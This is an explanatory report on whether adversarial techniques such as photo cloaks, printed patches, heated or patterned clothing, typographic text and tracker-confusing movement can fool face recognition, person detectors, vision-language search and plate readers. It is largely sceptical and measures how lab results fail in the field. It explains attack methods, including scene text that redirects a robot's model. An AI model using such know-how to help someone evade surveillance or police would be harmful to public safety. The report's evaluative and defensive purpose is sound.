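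Researchers tested Fawkes, a tool that "cloaks" photos to mislead face recognition models, on pictures of 530 celebrities. By then, people had downloaded it more than 500,000 times. The original version, released in July 2020, substantially raised the error rate of only one of the models they tried, the one its designers had used to calculate the cloaks. An update in April 2021 worked every time against a newer model but failed against MagFace, a face model published the month before. A rival tool called LowKey defeated MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, that the researchers had adapted for faces.

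Switching to an updated cloak did little to protect people who had already used the old one. When half of a person's photographs had the original cloak and half had the update, the newer model that the update was designed to defeat misidentified her only 6% of the time. A single uncloaked photograph was also enough to remove most of the protection.

A company doesn't have to wait, either, because anyone can download the cloaking software and use it to train a model that resists cloaks. The researchers did this by making pairs of cloaked and normal pictures and training a model to give both the same embedding. Before this training, the model misidentified people who used cloaks 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else. Afterwards, cloaks made no difference. The researchers also trained a model to detect cloaked pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were cloaked,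 so cloaking could draw attention to the people who use it.

The researchers note that the advantage shifts to someone who changes her appearance in front of a camera, because the operator has already chosen a model and she can adapt to it. She may lose that advantage if somebody later searches the stored footage with a better model.

### Newer tests of photo cloaking

Later results mostly support the sceptics. In *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried Fawkes and two similar tools on the Amazon and Face++ services, and most of the protected photographs still matched. Ordinary picture compression, which social networks apply automatically, also weakened Fawkes. The test was harsh because it compared each protected photograph with its own original, which is easier to match than a new picture from a street camera. The researchers were also promoting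 a rival tool. Even so, a service that had failed every time in 2020 now recognised most of the faces.

*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) gives a reason why cloaks work so much better in laboratories than against real systems. Studies often shrink the whole photograph to the size the model accepts. Real systems find the face, rotate and resize it to put the eyes, nose and mouth in standard positions, and crop out the rest, which disrupts the cloak's finely calculated pattern. One standard method protected 72% of photographs in the usual laboratory test but only 13% on Face++.

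The same researchers then recalculated the cloaks to account for the processing. On three recent face models, protection with the standard method rose from 2% to 47%, and on Face++ it rose by 27 percentage points. Cloaking may therefore work better than the earlier failures suggest, at least against current models. The new cloaks do not protect photographs that companies have already collected, and they will also have to work against future models.

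A more basic problem for most offenders is that cloaking can affect only a system that relies on photographs they or their friends have posted. British police search custody photographs, which the suspect cannot alter.

### Searching video in words

Police can now search for someone without a photograph. A *vision-language model* takes both images and text, and can describe a scene or find one that fits a description.

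CLIP is a well-known example. One part turns a picture into an embedding, and another does the same for text. Training on captioned pictures moved each picture's embedding closer to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Software can then compare a written description with thousands of frames, using the same kind of similarity score as a face matcher. Larger vision-language models attach a full language model, so they can also answer questions about a picture.

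Flock announced in August 2025 that it was adding plain-language search to its police products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025). Its search tool, FreeForm, can also send real-time alerts and search video from other companies' cameras, according to Flock Safety's product page *Flock FreeForm*.

US police have used Flock to search for people as well as cars. Records that reporters reviewed for 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* contain at least hundreds of such searches, including "person on skateboard" and "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some searches mentioned the person's race or signs of their political views, and some covered many hundreds of cameras at once.

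Flock is also testing OS Investigate, a tool that searches for people and vehicles by their patterns of movement, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*. Gizmodo reported that the tool accepts requests in ordinary language and that a small group of police agencies is trying it. Both accounts draw on an investigation by WIRED, whose reporters reconstructed part of Flock's software from code on its website. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* reports that the software includes warnings about possible mistakes.

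With these tools, an offender who covers her face can still be found by a search for an orange vest and a construction hat, although changing her clothes might prevent that. A clothing match is also much weaker evidence than a face match, since many people own an orange vest.

### When the scene contains writing

Vision-language models recognize written words, which gives them a weakness that face matchers don't have. In the best-known demonstration, from 2021, researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified it as an iPod. This is called a *typographic attack*, and it works because CLIP's embedding of a picture reflects the words in it as well as the objects, and the words can outweigh the objects.

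*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,162 photographs of real objects next to misleading words. Across 99 vision-language models, the words reduced accuracy by an average of 26%, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on using stickers to mislead household robots. Large, recent models were still vulnerable, particularly when their image-processing component was vulnerable. Models with a larger language component resisted the attack better and also understood the writing better. Words added by computer had much the same effect as handwritten ones, so researchers can test this attack cheaply by editing photographs.

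Newer attacks make the writing look natural in the scene. In a method called SceneTAP, a language model chooses words and a position for them that are likely to mislead the model under attack but seem natural to a person. *Not What You Asked For* reports that this also worked in physical scenes. Some models also treat writing as an instruction, so it can do more than cause a wrong label. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack called CHAI, in which text in a scene changes what a robot does. The paper itself is about text that slows a robot down by making its model reason for too long.

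All of these experiments used general-purpose models or robots, not a police search tool, and the 26% figure can't be read directly as the share of suspects a search would miss. Suppose a picture of an apple scores 0.30 for "apple" and 0.20 for "iPod", and a label raises the "iPod" score to 0.35. A model that has to choose one name now picks the wrong one, but a search for "apple" still finds the picture because its "apple" score is still 0.30. To hide the picture from that search, the label would have to lower its "apple" score below those of many other pictures.

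An offender also can't know what description an officer will type. Writing on her jacket might lower her score for one description but leave her easy to find with another. If a witness remembered the words, they would also be a very specific thing to search for.

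## Do attacks from the laboratory survive a real camera?

A pattern pasted into a photograph on a computer reaches the model exactly as the software calculated it. A printed pattern has to pass through a camera first, and it usually loses some of its effectiveness, sometimes nearly all of it.

### From the computer to the camera

Printing, fabric folds, a slanted view and changing light all distort a worn pattern, so designers average over many viewing conditions.

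A camera captures less detail from a patch that is farther away. Suppose a patch on someone's jacket is 100 pixels wide and 100 pixels high at 3 metres from the camera. At 10 metres it is 30 by 30, so a pattern that filled 10,000 pixels now fills 900. Each pixel blends colours that were separate before, which weakens the attack, as Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*.

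The camera also adjusts the picture's brightness and colour balance, reduces noise and sharpens edges, in ways that vary between cameras. Most systems then compress the video to save storage, which discards fine detail and can weaken a pattern, as it did with the Fawkes photo cloaks. Dela Cruz and colleagues list variation between cameras among the field's unresolved problems.

An attack has to survive the losses from every step at once, and modest losses can add up to a large one. If printing, folds, distance, angle, light, processing and compression each preserved 80% of a pattern's effect, and the losses multiplied, only 21% of the effect would remain. Real losses don't combine so neatly.

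### The same patches on screen and on paper

Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured the difference directly. They calculated patches for five objects, including a bottle, a cup and a small model car, and filmed the objects from half a metre away. They compared the confidence of two detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Confidence is a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the object is to be there.

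| Average confidence | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Patch added by computer | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Same patch, printed | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The printed patches kept only about a fifth of their digital effect against YOLOv3 and a quarter against Faster R-CNN.

The researchers identified two causes. One was colour. Even with an industrial printer that costs about $35,000, 99% of the pixels in photographs of the printed patches differed from the originals. The other was noise in the camera's picture. When the researchers photographed an unchanging scene every 30 seconds in a controlled room, 78% of the pixels changed from one picture to the next. These percentages count even a change of one brightness level, so they measure how common the differences were but not how large.

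The patches were fairly weak even before they were printed. When the researchers added them by computer, the detector's average confidence stayed above 0.5, a common cut-off for reporting a detection. The experiment also involved no people, and the researchers had a reason to stress the failure of printing because they were proposing an alternative.

In their alternative, a projector shines a pattern onto the object while a camera films the result, and software keeps adjusting the pattern based on the colours and noise the camera records. With one lens, this lowered YOLOv3's confidence in a stop sign to 0, while a printed patch left it at 1.00. So a pattern can work through a real camera if its designer can test and adjust it on the scene, which someone walking towards a police van can't do.

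The projector attack was much less effective against a camera with two lenses. When the team kept the higher of the two lenses' scores, the confidence for the model car rose from 0.16 to 0.59, and for the cup from 0.15 to 0.53.

### Strong results, often at short range

Other teams report much better results with wearable items. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, describe volunteers in offices and corridors who disappeared from the detector's output when they put on a printed patch. The team first tested its patches digitally against eight detectors, including Faster R-CNN and versions of YOLO from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9. It then ran 20 trials at each position in front of a camera, and reports high success rates from straight ahead and acceptable ones from 30 degrees to either side.

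However, the wearer was only 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres from the camera, which the researchers don't name. They count 1.5 metres as "far-range" for surveillance, but a camera on a lamp post is further than that from almost everyone it films.

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, tested a T-shirt in more varied places: a lift, a street, a room and a shopping mall. The shirt looks plain black until the wearer turns on a heater that makes a pattern appear. They filmed it with a DJI Matrice 4T drone's camera, which records both visible light and heat, and report that the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

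That is better than the patterns did on the computer. When the team added them to a standard set of ordinary photographs, the patterns hid 38% to 54% of the people, depending on the detector (YOLOv3, YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN or DETR). The difference may be partly because the researchers made shirts only from the ten patterns that had worked best on the computer, so a typical pattern would probably do worse than 80%.

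Bagley and colleagues ran a more systematic test. They stood life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities in a laboratory and displayed the patches on a screen in front of them, so they could change the patch without changing the pose or the light. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away and from a wide range of angles, and ran the images through YOLOv2, the same detector that Thys and colleagues attacked in 2019.

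The patches generally had less effect at longer distances, but the results had large jumps that the researchers could not fully explain. Some patches kept working at surprisingly steep angles. When real people wore them and moved around, the patches failed in most positions.

The team also tried the patches on detectors that it had not used to design them. Several of these attacks transferred well on the computer, but the researchers wrote that in front of a camera "the transferability results were not good enough to be reported". If other teams also leave out their failures, published work will make physical attacks look more reliable than they are. None of these four teams tested a commercial surveillance product.

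### Why one missed frame is not enough

Suppose the woman with the outstanding warrant wears a pattern that hides her from a person detector in 90% of frames. She is in view for 50 frames, which is two seconds of video at 25 frames a second. If every frame were an independent chance, the probability that the detector would miss her in all of them would be:

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5%

To have an even chance of staying hidden for those two seconds, she would need a pattern that worked in 98.6% of frames.

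Real frames are not independent, because neighbouring frames show her at nearly the same angle and distance and in the same light. A pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. Suppose the 50 frames fall into five stretches of ten, and the pattern either works or fails for each whole stretch. Her chance of staying hidden is then 0.9⁵, or 59%. If conditions never changed, it would be 90%.

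This dependence can also reduce her chance of staying hidden. Suppose the pattern always works from the front and never from the side, and everyone who walks past this camera is side-on for five of the 50 frames. The pattern hides her in 90% of frames, but she has no chance of staying hidden for the whole walk. An average success rate is therefore of little use for predicting whether she will stay hidden throughout unless the researchers also report when the failures happen.

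These calculations assume that a single detection gives her away. That is roughly true of the Corsight face system, which keeps the highest-scoring frame. But many trackers ignore very brief detections, because detectors sometimes report people who aren't there. If a tracker needs two detections in a row before it starts following someone, her chance of avoiding it over 50 independent frames rises from 0.5% to about 64%.

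Once a tracker has started following an attacker, she is much harder to lose. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) studied trackers for self-driving cars, which also have to handle missed detections. With the settings earlier researchers recommended for video at 30 frames a second, a tracker starts a path after six detections in a row and drops it only after 60 frames without one. An attacker who is already being tracked therefore has to avoid detection for two seconds without a break. Jia and colleagues calculated that this takes a success rate of more than 98%, which no attack they knew of could reach. Some real systems drop a path sooner, which would make the attacker's task easier.

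### When the tracker follows the wrong person

A tracker uses each person's path so far to predict where they will be in the next frame. It then pairs the new detections with its predictions to minimize the overall mismatch. Some trackers also compare people's appearance.

If two people are close together, the tracker can give one person's number to the other, which is called an *identity switch*. Suppose officers are following the woman as "person 7", and the number moves to a man walking beside her. The detector has not missed anybody and the screen still shows a person 7, but the officers are now following the man, who may be innocent. After a missed frame, the tracker can usually pick her up again from its prediction, but an identity switch may last until an officer notices it or another part of the system, such as face recognition, corrects it.

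Shifting an object's reported position can make a tracker lose it in far fewer frames than hiding the object would. Jia and colleagues edited driving videos so that the detector reported a car slightly to one side of its true position, and the tracker then predicted that the car would continue in the wrong direction. Altering three frames in a row this way made the tracker lose the real car nearly every time, while hiding the car for three frames worked at most 25% of the time. They tested only 20 video clips and made all the changes on a computer.

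Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later tried a physical version in *PapMOT*, using patches printed on boards. The patches made the detector report an extra person overlapping the real one, so the tracker could give the real person's number to the false detection. In one demonstration, the person's number changed within 30 frames. Plain white and black boards of the same size had no such effect, so covering part of the body doesn't explain the change.

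The team tested its three patches at distances of up to 10 metres, but each worked only within a narrower range, somewhere between 0.8 and 4.1 metres. The patches also generally had to face the camera almost squarely.

An attacker can even confuse a tracker without a pattern, just by how they move near another pedestrian. Wang, Man and colleagues tested this in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025). They calculated the movements in a simulator using a tracker called SORT, then tried the same movements on five other trackers. For the real test, they filmed people from a rooftop, and the attackers used simpler movements because nobody can follow a computed path exactly. The table shows how often identities switched when the two people wore similar clothes.

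| Tracker | Attack in simulation | Attack with real people | Real people, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 100% | 30% | 8% |
| ByteTrack | 89% | 40% | 12% |
| OC-SORT | 92% | 27.5% | 6% |
| Deep OC-SORT | 93% | 45% | 14% |
| BoT-SORT | 74% | 6.5% | 4% |
| StrongSORT | 84% | 0% | 0% |

Every tracker did much better outdoors than in the simulator. StrongSORT, which the attack had fooled 84% of the time in simulation, made no mistakes outdoors. The researchers suggest that its more flexible way of predicting movement helped. They also point out that the simulator gave the trackers exact positions, while in real video one person often blocks the camera's view of another.

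Trackers also confuse people by accident, as the last column shows. Deep OC-SORT switched identities in 14% of ordinary crossings, so the attack accounts for about 31 percentage points of the 45% rate. When the two people wore different clothes, the attack's success rate against Deep OC-SORT fell by half, to 22.5%, because that tracker also compares appearance.

An offender would find even the higher rates hard to use. The attackers in this experiment could not see the tracker's output while they moved. An offender on a street couldn't see it either, so she wouldn't know whether the officers were following her or somebody else.

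### Cameras that record heat or near-infrared light

A thermal camera records the heat a person gives off rather than the light that bounces off them, so it works even in complete darkness. Most printed patterns barely show up in its images, because the different colours of ink are at nearly the same temperature. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), a paper on attacking thermal cameras, explains that attacks on ordinary cameras depend on colour contrast and fine texture, which hot or cold materials can't directly reproduce.

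Clothing can also make thermal detectors less accurate. In *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022) made a garment with a calculated pattern of warmer and cooler areas, which lowered a standard measure of a thermal detector's accuracy by 64.6%. As with printed patches, garments without a calculated pattern had much less effect. A random pattern of the same kind lowered the measure by 28.3%, and clothing that blocked heat everywhere by 22.8%.

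*Near-infrared* cameras, unlike thermal ones, record reflected light, as ordinary cameras do. This light is just beyond the red that people can see and often comes from the camera's own lamps, so the camera can photograph a face in the dark. Some researchers expected face recognition to be harder to fool when it uses near-infrared pictures, because these vary less with the lighting and contain less information for an attacker to manipulate.

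Cohen and Sharif tested that idea in *Accessorize in the Dark* using printed glasses, an approach Sharif had helped develop in 2016. Three people wore the glasses in a dark room while a near-infrared camera took ten pictures per attempt. Across six models, evasion worked in 98% of pictures and impersonation in 78%. Against one model specially trained to resist such attacks, impersonation worked only 37% of the time, but evasion still worked 97% of the time.

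Those figures come from attacks on models the researchers had full access to. The attacks were much less reliable when used on other models. Evasion glasses designed on LightCNN-DVG and tried on an unrelated model, ResNeSt, worked 39% of the time on the computer and never in front of the camera. Between closely related models, physical evasion worked 23% to 63% of the time. As in the 2016 study, an evasion counted as a success whenever the model's best match was someone other than the wearer.

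### Fooling two sensors at once

Some systems pair a visible-light camera with a thermal camera. They may merge the two pictures before looking for people, combine the information partway through the model, or run two separate detectors and compare the results. If a system reports a person when either detector finds one, an evader has to fool both. A garment that independently fooled each detector in 80% of frames would fool both in only 64%.

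Early patches meant to fool both visible and thermal cameras worked mainly from the front, within about 30 degrees to either side. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a shirt and trousers designed to work from every direction. Some areas carry a pattern for the visible camera and others affect the thermal one, so neither pattern covers the other.

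The researchers attacked detectors that combine the pictures at an early, middle or late stage, and a pair of separate YOLOv11 detectors. The clothing hid people 99.6% of the time in computer tests and 71.0% of the time in the physical world. These are averages over different angles, distances and scenes. The researchers had full access to the detectors when they designed the patterns.

An attack success rate of 71% is a serious failure for a system that relies on a second camera for protection, though the system still detected the wearer in more than a quarter of cases. The researchers counted a person as hidden if the detector's confidence was below 0.6, so an operator who chose a lower threshold would probably detect the wearer more often.

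### Four questions to ask about an attack

Dela Cruz and colleagues propose judging attacks on surveillance by four questions:

- **Persistence:** does the failure last over time, or only for a frame?
- **Sensor:** which kinds of camera does the attack fool?
- **Carrier:** what does the attacker have to wear or carry?
- **Effect:** what goes wrong in the system as a whole?

The heated T-shirt has the advantage of targeting both visible and thermal cameras and of looking ordinary until the wearer switches it on. However, its success rate counts only missed detections, so it doesn't establish whether a tracker would lose the wearer. The movement attack needs no special clothing or other object, and its effect can be more serious because police may follow the wrong person, but its success depends heavily on which tracker they use.

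The survey also describes five stages of testing: digital tests on one model, short-range laboratory tests, tests with different distances and cameras, tests of whether the attack works over time, and tests with several sensors and with attacks that the wearer can switch on. Most papers cover only the early stages, so even a very high success rate in those tests is weak evidence that an attack would work against a street camera.

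The four questions leave out whether an attack transfers to a detector it wasn't designed to fool, which matters just as much to an offender. A garment could stay effective over time, fool two sensors and look ordinary, but still fail because the police use a different detector.

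## What has happened when researchers attacked commercial systems?

Very few researchers have published an attack on a surveillance product that police or businesses buy. The most widely reported attempt of 2026, which involved a small Toyota and a Flock plate reader, seemed much less successful on film than in the first news stories.

### The Toyota and the plate reader

Bill Swearingen, founder of the cybersecurity company SIXCYBER, spent about a year on noRecognition, a project that generates adversarial patterns for clothes and cars. He wants people to be able to "opt out of being tracked", according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). His software tests a pattern against a detector on a computer, adjusts the pattern and tests it again. Swearingen says the software has run about 31 million of these tests, and that its patterns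 have beaten all 11 open-source detectors he tried.

Each of the 31 million tests was one attempt in a search for a good pattern. The total measures how long the software searched, not how often a pattern worked, and most of the attempts may have failed.

Swearingen may also have used more than one pattern to beat the 11 detectors. He says that "beating a single model is a solved problem for me" and that he is now looking for one pattern that works on many models at once, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). If he had 11 patterns that each beat a different detector and failed against the other ten, he could truthfully say that he had beaten all 11. But a driver can put only one pattern on her car, and it would have a 1 in 11 chance of working against a detector picked at random from the 11.

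Open-source detectors also differ from finished products. According to a conference preview on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Swearingen tested his patterns on the same model architectures used in Clearview AI, Axon's police body cameras and Palantir's systems. An architecture is the arrangement of a model's layers, so two companies that train the same architecture on different pictures end up with different models. An attack probably transfers more often between models that share an architecture, but it may still fail, as Cohen and Sharif's printed glasses often did on closely related face models.

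In August 2026, Swearingen announced that he had defeated a commercial camera system made by Flock. He and Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and driven it past a Flock camera during the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas. "We proved it was effective," he told TechCrunch. He said that the camera recorded the car but the software did not classify it as a car.

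Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026) cautioned that this was "still a single test" and that Donut Media had not yet released its video. Some others were less careful. Bitdefender, which sells security software, said on its blog that the project generated patterns "capable of defeating the algorithms built into surveillance cameras".

The video was out by early September, and Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* describes a much weaker result. The camera easily detected the Yaris without the pattern. It also detected the car with the pattern, which at times seemed to have no effect. The camera missed the car only after the team had covered so much of it that it was no longer practical to drive. Carscoops called the result a "wildly impractical proof of concept".

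The film is still better evidence than the announcement, because it compares the same car with no covering, some covering and more covering. Plate readers make mistakes even when nobody attacks them, and Tsui (2026), in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, lists "dangerous inaccuracies" among the problems with introducing them. One missed car could be an ordinary error, but the comparison makes that less likely. However, Carscoops doesn't report how many times the car passed the camera with each amount of covering. It is also unclear whether the August success involved the fuller covering. If it did, Swearingen's claim was accurate but left out the most important condition.

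A reliable way to avoid detection by a plate reader would be valuable to an offender. Swearingen says the camera saves a photograph only when its software detects a vehicle with enough confidence. If that is right, police could not find an undetected car later by searching the stored pictures, whereas they could find it in footage from a camera that records continuously.

But a pattern that works only some of the time could be worse than no pattern. Suppose it prevents each camera from photographing the car 80% of the time, and a journey passes ten cameras. If the results at each camera are independent, the chance that none of them photographs the car is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Officers can also search by a car's appearance, and very few cars look like this one, so a single photograph could be enough to find it.

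The video also featured Benn Jordan, who has altered number plates so that people can still read them but software reportedly can't. An altered plate would be far less conspicuous than a patterned car, but neither Carscoops article gives a success rate.

Carscoops' account of the video includes no reply from Flock. In a post first published in November 2025, Flock Safety (2025) did respond to a white paper on the security of its devices and Android apps, but that is a separate issue from whether a pattern can fool the detector.

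Flock has also objected to plate reader tests by IPVM, an independent tester of security equipment. A spokesperson told a Texas newspaper that IPVM had used a "sterile indoor lab environment" that could not produce realistic results. IPVM tests plate readers outdoors, and Flock later corrected the statement. The Toyota test would be harder to dismiss as unrealistic because it used a real car and a Flock camera, though Flock could reasonably ask how the team set up the camera.

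### The shirt in Berlin

The artist Simon Weckert designed his "digital camouflage" shirt with Berlin police cameras in mind. The police had recently installed the cameras, which have object recognition, outside Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station. They are the first such cameras the city's police have run, according to Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*. Weckert says the system can detect somebody lying on the ground, and he worries that it will send police to homeless people.

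Koebler tried the shirt himself. He stood in front of a camera connected to a large screen, and the software drew a green box around him with the label "PERSON". The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of his body and came back when he moved it away. He did this more than once, so it's unlikely that the detector missed him by chance.

However, the camera belonged to Weckert and ran YOLO, the public detector he had used to design the pattern. While designing it, he could keep changing the pattern until the software failed. Koebler also held the shirt up to the camera instead of wearing it, so the pattern stayed flat and faced forwards.

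Weckert can say only that the shirt works against YOLO, because the police have not said which software they use at Kottbusser Tor. YOLO is a sensible guess, since many surveillance cameras run some version of it. But there are many versions, and a company can retrain any of them on its own pictures. Weckert plans to design a new pattern for each new version.

Walking past the station in the shirt wouldn't settle the question either. The cameras are used to detect events such as a fight or a person lying down, so a wearer who just walked by would see no response whether the software had missed her or had detected her without identifying such an event.

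### Clothes for sale

People are already buying clothes like these. Swearingen sought $5,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter for a line of noRecognition clothing. He had raised more than $130,000 by a 31 August interview for Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports that 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 by 4 September, or about $171 each. About two-thirds of the money therefore came in before Carscoops reported how the Toyota had done on film.

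Fast Company Middle East reports that the line includes a T-shirt, a sweatshirt and a neck gaiter, and that each item has a pattern generated for one person. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train their models on them. This is a sensible precaution, since Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used a public photo-cloaking tool to train a model that recognized faces despite the tool's cloaks. But the secrecy also makes the patterns harder for outsiders to test. Because every buyer gets a different pattern, a successful test of one shirt is only limited evidence that another will work.

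Swearingen stresses in the podcast interview that detecting a person and recognising a face are different problems, so buyers shouldn't expect a shirt to protect them from a police camera van.

Other companies have sold adversarial clothing for years. A technology reporter bought several pieces for the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, paying from $8 for a medical mask to $770 for the most expensive garment. She set up a popular home security camera in Paris to alert her phone whenever it detected a person, then walked in front of it. It detected her in ordinary clothes but missed her in several of the garments.

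Those results are surprisingly good for clothes that anyone can order online. But a different program, which finds people by their body pose, detected her in the garments every time. The review doesn't say how many times she walked past the camera in each garment, or how far away she was. A home camera may also run a smaller and less accurate model than a police system.

Buyers may also misunderstand what the clothes are supposed to do. Cap_able, an Italian label, attracted wide press coverage for knitwear that it said made the wearer invisible to face recognition. NtechLab, which sells face recognition, replied that its technology worked anyway, according to Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*. Both companies had a product to defend, but both could have been right about their own tests. According to the Mozilla Foundation, Cap_able tests its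 clothes against YOLO, which finds people and objects but does not identify anyone. A sweater could fool YOLO while NtechLab's software still recognised the wearer's face.

Rachele Didero, Cap_able's founder, told The New York Sun that it was "not possible" for the garments to stay effective forever, although the buyer would still have "a beautiful garment with a deep meaning" (*The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology*). The sweater cost $450.

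Specialists who have spoken to the press are mostly sceptical of anti-surveillance clothing. Yaacov (2026) reports in *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* that experts caution that the effect depends on the surveillance system and the conditions. Vargas (2026) concludes in *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don't expect an invisibility cloak* that the clothes confuse only certain systems and work better as a statement about privacy than as protection. Schneier calls the clothing "mostly security theater", meaning that it makes people feel safer without making them much safer. He quotes an expert named Bell, who says that none of the products are "tried and tested" but that wearing them is still a visible sign of resistance. That might be a good reason for a protester to buy a shirt, but a burglar gains nothing from making a statement, and witnesses are likely to remember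 the clothing.

### Home cameras and face recognition services

At Def Con in 2024, two researchers from HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, made a Wyze home camera misclassify an intruder as a dog or an object after hacking the camera (SC Media, 2024). This shows that a detector inside a real product can be fooled, but an intruder who controlled the camera might have easier ways to avoid an alert. HiddenLayer also has a commercial reason to publicise weaknesses in AI, just as NtechLab has one to play them down.

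The Mozilla Foundation's reporter tried glasses designed to block or reflect the infrared light that some cameras use to map faces. Her home camera still detected a person, but her iPhone no longer recognised her. A colleague had the same problem logging in to a Windows computer. These results are limited evidence about police cameras. A phone should stay locked when a match is uncertain, because the owner can type a passcode instead and a false match could let in a thief. A street system often has to accept less certain matches, since its targets aren't cooperating. Glasses that affect infrared light may also do little against a camera that relies on visible light.

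Researchers have attacked commercial face recognition services more often than commercial cameras, mainly because anyone with an account can send pictures to these services. The results vary widely. Sharif and colleagues' attack on Face++ succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the bold make-up that Noever and McKee tried never stopped a commercial service from finding a face. Fawkes, a photo-cloaking tool, worked against all three services its designers tried in 2020 but failed on most photographs in a 2025 test.

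In most of these tests, the researchers uploaded digitally edited images, so the attack didn't have to work through a real camera. Chen and colleagues came closer to real use by including three physical devices, but their attack needs an insider's help at enrolment.

The disguise study by Petrelli and colleagues had the opposite limitation. Its volunteers walked up to a camera, but the three face models were open-source, not commercial. The National Physical Laboratory tested a commercial product, but on volunteers who weren't trying to hide. None of these studies had dozens of volunteers do their best to evade a commercial system while walking past it, which would be a much more useful test.

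### What happened with traffic signs

The closest thing to a large test of this kind was of traffic sign recognition in cars. Many new cars use a camera and a recognition model to read signs, for instance to show the driver the speed limit. Researchers had shown that stickers and other physical changes could make such models miss a real sign or report a fake one, but they had mainly tested academic models. In 2025, at the computer security conference NDSS, Wang, Xie and colleagues presented what they describe as the first large-scale measurement of these attacks on commercial systems.

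Some existing attacks worked 100% of the time against particular functions of particular commercial systems. But they did not generalise to other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than the researchers had expected.

The researchers think one major reason may be that commercial systems commonly keep signs in memory. Once the software has recognised a sign at a certain place, it can retain that sign even if it fails to detect it in later frames.

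This makes a sign harder to hide, just as one clear frame can reveal a person walking past a camera. If a car has ten independent chances to detect a stop sign, a sticker that works 90% of the time on each will hide the sign all ten times only about 35% of the time.

Memory has the opposite effect on an attack that makes the car report a sign that isn't there, making it more likely to succeed. Suppose a fake sign fools the model in only 20% of looks. If the system remembers the sign after one mistake, the probability that it is fooled at some point in ten looks is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Wang and colleagues developed measures of attack success that take memory into account and used them to re-examine earlier attacks. Some of their results directly contradicted claims in previous papers.

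The study did not test any surveillance system, but some surveillance software has a comparable kind of memory. The Corsight face system, for example, keeps each person's highest-scoring frame. The study also gives a general reason to be cautious about attacks that researchers have tried only on academic models, because a commercial product contains more than the model.

A traffic sign, however, is flat and stays still, so an attack that works on one could fail on a jacket. Nobody has published a comparable study of surveillance products, so it is also unclear whether they differ from one another more than cars do.

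### How much a few successes can prove

One well-documented failure proves that a product can fail. If a vendor claimed that no pattern could hide a car from its camera, a single video of the camera missing a patterned car would refute the claim, provided the camera would have detected the car without the pattern.

A single success is very weak evidence about how often an attack works, though. A method that works only 5% of the time will still work on the first try one time in 20. More generally, if an attack succeeds in all n attempts, the lowest true success rate that is reasonably consistent with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is:

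0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all successful | Lowest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

A team would need 59 successes in a row to be confident that an attack works at least 95% of the time, and even then only under conditions like those in the test. If the team drove past one camera 59 times on one sunny afternoon, it would still know little about whether the attack works on a different camera at night, or on the same camera after a software update.

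News coverage also favours the successes. Suppose ten people each try a method once, and it works 10% of the time. There is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and whoever succeeds is the most likely to post a video. Viewers would need to know about the other nine attempts to judge the method fairly.

A failed attack can mislead too, because it doesn't prove that a vendor's product is secure. The first covering on the Toyota didn't work, but another designer might find a better pattern, or the same pattern might work against another company's camera.

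Even one genuine failure caught on film gives a police force good reason to investigate, because every camera with the same software may share the weakness. But one success on somebody else's camera gives an offender very little evidence that the method will work on a particular street.

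## What do official tests say about the security of recognition models?

The best-known official tests of face recognition come from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen. Most of this work measures accuracy on ordinary pictures, but in 2023 NIST also published a large test of software meant to detect masks, photographs and other fakes.

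### Searching millions of mugshots

NIST's one-to-many test searches for one face in a collection of up to 12 million people. It measures both missed matches and false ones.

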